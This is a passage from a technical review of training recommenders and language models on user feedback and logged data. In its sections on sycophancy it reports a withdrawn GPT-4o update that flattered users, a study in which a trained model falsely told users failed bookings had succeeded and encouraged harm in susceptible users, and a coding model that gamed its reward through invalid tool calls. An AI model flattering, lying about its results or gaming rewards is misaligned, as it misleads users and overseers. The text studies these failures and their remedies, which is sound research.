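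Han and colleagues had chosen the signal with some care. Users whose share of replies with hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. Across ten earlier model versions, predicted and actual changes in reactions correlated at 0.95. But none of those versions had been trained to increase hearts, and the correlation between hearts and retention does not show that producing more hearts makes people stay.

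### Why another Meta team avoided direct optimisation

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict user signals, including whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. They concluded that such models were unfit for direct optimisation, for four reasons:

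- Users often skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the thumbs-up model favours long answers over questions.
- People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the model rewards flattery.
- The share of positive feedback differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model can therefore predict feedback by recognising the use instead of judging the reply.
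- The models give too much weight to how satisfied the user seemed in earlier turns and too little to the latest reply.

The last two faults would cancel out if they added the same amount to the score of every possible reply to a prompt. They do harm when a reply can change the apparent use, for example by turning an ordinary chat romantic, or when the model hardly distinguishes between good and bad replies.

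Nie and colleagues used trained annotators' comparisons of replies as the main reward. They used the thumbs-up and continuation models only for additional scores in *rejection sampling*, which trains a model on the winners of best-of-N sampling. This limits how far the user signals can move the policy.

They also limited how often the reward model may score a new version above the old one. For version 12, this win rate was 70.7% on prompts from user traffic but 43.7% on internal prompts, and user engagement depth fell by 2.9%. They now treat 60% as ideal and 65% as the ceiling. This failure looks like ordinary over-optimisation of a learned reward, so it is weak evidence about whether the user signals were biased.

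Seven of the eight versions released to the public raised engagement. Engagement is itself a form of user behaviour, so these gains do not show that people were better off. The decision to keep user signals out of direct training rests on a small study and the failure of version 12. A live comparison of the two approaches would be stronger evidence.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

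The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It also changed the use of memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's account includes no test of the thumbs data alone, so the case suggests that the data contributed, but not that they were the only cause.

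It is better established that the checks failed. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small live test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user signals. OpenAI had no specific evaluation for sycophancy before the release.

A staged release guards against noise, but a biased policy will pass if training optimised for thumbs-up and the test also counts them. In the opening example, a perfectly run test would confirm that flattery raises the thumbs-up rate from 35% to 40%.

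### Training that targets a few users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. Users tended to give bad feedback when the model told them about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

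In a simulated therapy setting, only 2% of users were inclined to reward harmful encouragement. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and behaved appropriately with the rest. Pessimism would not necessarily prevent this, because 2% of a log of 100,000 conversations is 2,000 records, enough to estimate a feedback rate to within about 0.01. The problem would also barely show in average feedback, since a rise from 30% to 90% positive feedback in that group raises the overall rate by only 1.2 percentage points.

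Two remedies helped only partly. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training set, though it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task it replaced lying with subtler attempts to talk users out of booking. The users were simulated and some of the settings were deliberately unrealistic, so the experiments show that training can produce harmful behaviour, but not how often it does.

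### Where direct user signals worked

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), from the short-video company Kuaishou, reports a more favourable result. It compares two ways of training the company's recommender, which generates the next video to show. One uses a learned reward model that combines several objectives. The other uses feedback on videos people actually saw, based mainly on how long they watched.

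Raw watch time favours long videos. To correct for this, the engineers compare each viewing with the same user's past viewings of videos of similar length. If a user watches a ten-minute video for longer than 80% of comparable ones, the viewing scores 0.8. The engineers label the top quarter of scores in each batch +1 and explicit dislikes −1, and leave the rest out of training.

Live tests gave these changes relative to the previous system:

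| App and measure | Reward model | User signals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou: time in app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Kuaishou: watch time | +0.537% | +0.610% | +0.118% |
| Kuaishou: comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |
| Kuaishou Lite: time in app | +0.163% | +0.213% | +0.207% |
| Kuaishou Lite: watch time | +0.503% | +0.172% | −0.398% |
| Kuaishou Lite: comments | +11.3% | +4.0% | +7.0% |

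User signals did better on time spent in the app in both cases, but did better on watch time only in the main app. The reward model did better on likes, follows and comments in both cases.

The advantage in time is small. An earlier test of the same user-signal method gave gains in app time of 0.227% and 0.353%, compared with 0.299% and 0.213% in the later test. The results of these two tests differ by more than the results of the two methods. The reward model was also at a disadvantage in the comparison, because computing costs limited it to 1% of users.

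The report argues that direct feedback avoids reward hacking, in which a policy exploits faults in its reward. Direct feedback removes the errors of a learned reward model, but any bias in the feedback remains. Kuaishou's most important measure was time in the app, which is closely related to the watch time it rewarded, so there was little room for bias by that measure. But time in the app does not capture other effects of the new system. When OneRec-V2 handled all requests in a test group, views of newly uploaded videos fell by 45% in the main app and 37% in Lite. That test compared whole systems, so it does not show that the reward based on user feedback caused the fall.

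Whether users keep a coding assistant's edits is another feedback signal. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor trains its coding model on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In live tests, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

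Even here, the model learned to exploit two gaps in the reward. Cursor had been discarding records with invalid tool calls (commands to read a file or run a program). This had the same effect as a reward of zero, which is better than a negative one, so the model began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. The model also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch, but they caught this one by monitoring the editing rate, which was not part of the reward. They changed the reward after seeing the rate fall.

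### What can help

The simplest safeguard is a small weight on user signals beside a better measure of quality. Suppose that careful reviewers judge the usefulness of three kinds of reply:

| Reply | Thumbs-up | Judged useful |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 35% | 60% |
| Friendly | 37% | 60% |
| Flattering | 40% | 50% |

If the service maximises usefulness plus w times the thumbs-up rate, it picks the friendly reply for any w between 0 and 3.3, and the flattering reply for any higher w. When w is small, the thumbs-up rate affects the choice only between replies of similar usefulness.

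A small weight limits some side effects without removing them. The best evidence is the Love-reaction experiment, which tested two weights on live users. The smaller weight lowered the helpfulness score by 4% instead of 16%, and Han and colleagues saw no repeated farewells with it. But it produced about 60% of the larger weight's increase in "bye" with a third of its gain in reactions, and safety violations rose just as much.

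A stricter option is a constraint that at least 58% of replies be useful, in which case the friendly reply wins at every positive w. The service should be pessimistic here too and require the lower bound on usefulness to exceed 58%. If estimated usefulness is 60%, a lower bound two standard errors below it reaches 58% only after about 2,400 judgements.

Support for constraints is mostly theoretical. Shapira and colleagues derive the policy that stays closest to the ordinary KL-penalised one without agreeing with false beliefs more often than the reference policy does. This amounts to subtracting a penalty from the reward for replies that agree with a false belief. In the thumbs-up example the penalty is 0.05, which equals the excess reward for flattery. The method needs a reliable way to detect such agreement. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted Love reactions only when helpfulness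 is high, but leave this to future work.

Combining several signals helps if their biases differ. Thumbs-up ratings and continued conversation may both favour flattery, in which case averaging them would not remove the bias. At Kuaishou, combining user signals with the reward model kept most of the gain in app time and increased comments more than user signals alone did. However, watch time was worse than with either method alone, so the evidence is mixed.

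Delayed signals, such as whether an edit survives or a user returns, may have different biases from immediate reactions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict from a single reply.

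When a service asks people to judge quality, it chooses which replies they see and what they judge, so their labels avoid some faults of voluntary feedback. These labels are noisy too, but training can average out much of the noise. Nie and colleagues trained reward models on single annotators' choices and tested them on comparisons where three annotators agreed. Accuracy rose from 67% to 71%, about the same gain as from training only on unanimous labels.

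Biases that raters share do not average out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people comparing replies tend to prefer those that match the user's views, and warns that a shift in raters' state can also bias their labels. Sharma and colleagues found that even a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes preferred the riskier response. Annotators therefore need specific questions, such as whether the reply corrected a false claim, and some of those questions should be used only to decide whether to release the policy, not to train it. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and said it would block a launch over poor behaviour even when live tests looked good.

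## When pessimism limits later learning or misses a change in users

Suppose the service with the three-action log deploys a policy that always shows C. It then collects records only of C, so it learns nothing more about B. If B's true click rate is 0.43 and C's is 0.35, the service loses 0.08 clicks per impression for as long as it keeps this policy.

Retraining on the longer log does not help. With the Beta(1,3) prior and a margin of one posterior standard deviation, B's lower bound stays at 0.225, while C's rises from 0.302 towards 0.35 as C accumulates records. This can happen without unusual bad luck, since an item with a true rate of 0.43 gets three or fewer clicks in seven impressions 65% of the time, and C ranks first in all of those cases.

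Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, prove that the worst-case total loss of the lower-confidence-bound (LCB) rule grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In their example, the best action has the fewest records and every other action always returns the same reward. If LCB passes over the best action in the first round, no later record can change the ranking. The total loss of an upper-bound rule eventually grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. For a single round, LCB is safer relative to the logging policy when the log is uneven, so caution suits a policy that will be used only briefly.

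A milder margin does not remove the problem. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, study two actions that start with N records each. If the true rates differ by less than about 1/√N, the probability that a pessimistic rule never chooses the better action is at least on the order of 1/√N, whatever its level of pessimism. The same holds for greedy choice. A hundred times as much initial data reduces this lower bound only to a tenth of its value.

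### Ways to keep learning, and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to choose actions at random on a small share of impressions. If clicks arrive at B's true rate, B needs about 45 more impressions before its lower bound passes 0.35. With uniform random choice on 1% of impressions, that takes about 13,500 impressions with three actions and about 1.1 million with 250. If the average item in the larger catalogue has a click rate 0.15 below that of the policy's usual choice, the service loses about 1,700 clicks to random choice over that period. It would recover them within about 21,000 impressions if it found an item with a click rate 0.08 above the usual choice's, but would not recover them if no such item exists.

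Occasional optimistic choices direct the exploration better. On a small share of impressions, the service shows the action with the highest upper bound, so it stops testing an item once that item looks clearly worse. If A's true rate is 0.30, about 85 impressions bring its upper bound below 0.35, at a cost of about four clicks. Banihashem and colleagues prove that when a share q of choices is optimistic, with a margin of √(η/n) for an action with n records, the total loss over T rounds is at most of the order of

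T · e^(−cη) + η/q

where c is a positive constant. The second term is the cost of waiting for optimistic choices, so halving their share doubles it. The first term covers runs of bad luck that push even the upper bound of a good action too low. To keep it small, η has to grow with log T.

An optimistic rule can also explore far too much. If the log covers every action but one, an upper-bound rule starts by showing only the missing one. Sentenac and colleagues limit this exploration with a budget. Their algorithm, OTO, keeps a cautious running estimate of how its exploratory choices have performed against a benchmark slightly below the safe action's initial lower bound. It shows the action with the highest upper bound while the budget is positive, and otherwise the one with the highest lower bound. The setting α controls the budget's size, and at α = 0 the algorithm never explores.

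The guarantee is loose. It allows an average loss of about 0.03 clicks per impression relative to the logging policy when α = 0.1, the confidence level is 95%, and a log of 102,000 records, in the same proportions as the three-action log, is followed by a million further rounds. The theory also does not account for context.

### Retraining at intervals

A third remedy is to deploy a policy, collect new records, and retrain on everything collected so far. Haddouche and Sakhi (2025), in *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing*, tested this on bandit problems made from image datasets, in which the right label earned a reward 80% of the time and any other label 20%. They started from a uniformly random policy and kept the total number of records fixed, changing only how many deployments they spread them over. The table shows the average reward of the final policy for the better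 of their two methods:

| Deployments | MNIST (10 actions) | CIFAR100 (100 actions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.678 | 0.207 |
| 5 | 0.766 | 0.380 |
| 10 | 0.791 | 0.455 |
| 100 | 0.789 | 0.558 |

Repeated pessimistic training helped here, especially with many actions, because each better policy collected more records of good actions. However, the convergence proof assumes that every deployed policy chooses the best action with at least some fixed positive probability in every context. A policy that always shows C violates this assumption, and B would still have only seven impressions after a hundred rounds of retraining. Retraining can solve this problem only if the deployed policies keep some randomness. Each deployment also needs its own release test, which limits how often a team can retrain.

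### Pessimism's Paradox

Cautious offline training might also make a language model more likely to get worse during later online training. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on recorded preferences using DPO with three values of β, where a higher value keeps the policy closer to the reference model. They then trained each version online on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward. They measured true performance as the share of exactly correct answers.

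To measure reward hacking, they divided the predicted reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and added up the positive differences over the run. This damage score was 31.1 at β = 0.310, 43.0 at β = 1.000 and 145.8 at β = 2.379.

Sahoo and colleagues attribute the pattern to lower entropy, meaning less randomness in the policy's output. In their account, a strongly conservative policy writes less varied responses, so online training has fewer ways to improve it. The reward models also disagree more about these responses, and training exploits their errors sooner.

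The evidence for this account is weak. Entropy was almost identical at all three levels (0.81 to 0.82). The account requires entropy to fall as β rises, but according to a derivation in the paper's appendix, it should increase. Disagreement between the reward models did increase, from 1.80 to 2.09. But the strength of the online KL penalty also depended on β, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of offline caution.

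The damage score is also hard to interpret. The difference was negative for most of training, which means accuracy had risen more than predicted reward, relative to their starting values. In the least conservative run, it reached about −3 million. A number that large could arise if the first measured accuracy was zero, because the formula would then divide by a tiny constant.

Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation with p < 0.05, but three conditions fall into a given order by chance one time in six. They tested one policy model on one task and give one score per condition, without error bars. Their recommended ceiling for β, 1.08, comes from fitting a curve with three parameters to three points.

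The paradox is therefore a hypothesis worth testing, but a poor reason to abandon offline caution. A better experiment would vary only the offline β, repeat each run with several seeds and compare plain accuracy. A team that plans to train online can similarly choose its offline setting based on results after the online phase.

### Why a narrow interval can miss a change in users

After 93,000 impressions with a click rate of 0.35, the 95% interval for C's click rate runs from 0.347 to 0.353. This interval describes the users and the period that produced the log. If tastes change and C's rate falls to 0.30 next month, the interval will no longer contain the true rate, and more data from the old period would only narrow it around the old rate.

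A change in the mix of contexts can reverse a ranking even if nobody's tastes change:

| | Established users | New users | Average with 10% new | Average with 40% new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.346 | 0.364 |
| C | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.362 | 0.308 |

A policy that must treat all users alike should switch from C to B as the share of new users grows. A policy that can distinguish the groups should always show C to established users and B to new ones, so a change in the mix of users affects only its average reward.

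Training only on recent records is one response to drift, but it wastes data. In experiments by Haddouche and Sakhi, the earlier method SCRM, which uses only the latest batch, did worse than their methods, which use all the batches. Their simulated users never changed, so the comparison doesn't measure any benefit of discarding old records. SCRM also used a different objective and batches of different sizes.

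### Learning for a future period

Old records remain useful when patterns repeat. IPS and doubly robust estimates measure how a policy would have done in the past. In *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025) present OPFV, an estimator that groups times by a feature such as the day of the week to estimate how a policy will do at a chosen future time.

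To estimate a policy's value for next Saturday, the method works as follows:

1. Fit a reward model that takes the time as an input, and average its predictions for next Saturday over the new policy's choices.
2. Take the logged Saturdays and compute the model's error on each record.
3. Multiply each error by the importance weight and by one divided by the share of records that fall on a Saturday, which is 7 if traffic is even.
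4. Add the average of these corrections over the whole log, counting other days as zero.

As with IPS, the log must support the new policy's actions, and it must also contain the relevant kind of day. Then the only remaining bias comes from the model's errors in predicting how next Saturday will differ from past ones. Using finer groups reduces this bias but leaves fewer records in each group. Relying on one day in seven makes an ordinary standard error about 2.6 times as large, so a pessimistic margin computed from the full log would be too narrow.

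Shimizu and colleagues turned the estimator into a policy gradient and tested it on KuaiRec, a log from Kuaishou. They trained on one month, tested on the next and used 100 videos as actions. The reward was watch time divided by the video's length:

| Method | Estimated future reward | Standard deviation over 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| OPFV, tuned time feature | 1.67 | 0.63 |
| OPFV, day of the week | 1.60 | 0.56 |
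| Reward regression | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Doubly robust | 1.15 | 0.57 |
| IPS | 1.02 | 0.70 |

The lead of 0.19 over reward regression is uncertain, because its standard error is about 0.22 if the runs are independent. In simulations where little of the reward followed a repeating pattern, OPFV estimated future values no better than standard methods. It cannot predict a change that has no precedent in the log, such as the arrival of a new competitor. Shimizu and colleagues mention that one could add pessimism to the gradient, but they did not test this.

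### Distributionally robust pessimism

Another approach, used by *distributionally robust* methods, is to prepare for any change up to a stated size by choosing the policy with the best worst-case value over a set of possible future conditions. Luong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, combine this with a margin for limited data.

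They measure a change by *optimal transport*, the lowest average cost of moving probability from one distribution to another. The user sets the cost of each move, so changing one patient's condition slightly can cost less than changing it greatly. One limit, or radius, applies to the mix of contexts and another to the rewards. The learner then takes three steps:

1. For each action in each context, find the lowest average reward that the reward radius allows.
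2. Subtract a margin that shrinks with the number of records.
3. Choose the policy with the highest worst-case average over all context mixes within the context radius.

The method doesn't need propensities, but it requires a finite set of contexts, each with some chance of appearing in the log. Within each context, the log only has to cover the actions of the best robust policy. The bound on the loss shrinks with 1/√n and has the best possible order. The bound extends single-policy coverage by giving more weight to poorly recorded contexts that could become common in the future.

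Extra robustness does not always change the policy. If a policy can choose freely in each context, the context radius does not affect its choices, as in the example of new and established users. If the cost of changing a reward is the size of the change, the first step subtracts the same amount from every action's reward, except where the result reaches zero, so the method chooses like an ordinary LCB. The radii matter when the policy cannot choose freely in each context or when the cost affects actions differently.

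Luong and colleagues first tested an unrestricted policy on logs from the fashion shop ZOZOTOWN. With 1,000 records, one part of the theoretical margin is already 0.04, about twice the click rates, so they scaled the margin by a constant tuned on held-out records. In the men's campaign, their method's estimated click rate was 2.155%, against 2.129% for the next best method. This difference is too small to count as evidence that their method is better, because even their largest test set, with about 274,000 rows, would give a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points at such a click rate.

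A test on data from the International Stroke Trial is more informative. Doctors had randomly assigned 19,435 patients to combinations of aspirin and heparin, and the reward was being alive and independent six months later. Luong and colleagues defined four contexts by age and consciousness. They limited how often a policy could prescribe heparin overall, so its choices in one context affected how often it could prescribe heparin in the others. They trained policies on patients from most countries and tested them on 2,002 patients from four others.

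The robust policy had an estimated success rate of 43.36%, compared with 36.30% for the same pessimistic learner with both radii set to zero. The 90% interval for the difference is 1.24 to 11.45 percentage points. This result supports preparing for a different mix of patients, though it comes from one trial and one choice of test countries.

Nobody can tell from the log how large the next change will be, so somebody has to choose the radii. Luong and colleagues based the context radius on differences between the training countries. A service could similarly base it on how much its mix of users has varied between past months. If the radius is too large, the policy gives up reward to protect against changes that never happen.

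### Unrecorded reasons for past choices

All the methods in this section assume that the log records whatever influenced both the old system's choice and the user's response. If it does not, the estimates suffer from *hidden confounding*. Suppose that an editor promotes B on days with major news, when readers click more on everything, but the log does not record the news. Half of all impressions fall on such days:

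| | Major news | Quiet day | True average | Average in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's click rate | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| C's click rate | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Share of impressions showing B | 90% | 10% | | |

C is better by 0.05 on both kinds of day, but B appears better by 0.11 in the overall averages. With a million records, each average has a standard error of about 0.0007, so a pessimistic policy picks B with high confidence. Estimating the propensities does not help, because a classifier without access to the news gives both actions a propensity of 50%, and IPS then returns the same wrong averages.

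If the serving system chose the action at random and recorded the probabilities it used, 90% or 10%, IPS would recover the true averages even without a record of the news. An ordinary reward regression would still be wrong. When a person chooses the action, there is usually no such probability to record.

B's observed rate is 0.43 on the half of impressions that showed it. Without further assumptions, its rate on the other half could be anything from 0 to 1, so its true average lies between 0.215 and 0.715. Likewise, C's true average lies between 0.16 and 0.66. More records of the same kind will not narrow these ranges.

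Choosing at random between B and C on a small share of impressions, where the editor cannot override the choice, resolves the question. If the service assigns B or C by a coin toss on 1% of a million impressions, the difference between their click rates has a standard error of about 0.01, small enough to detect C's advantage of 0.05.
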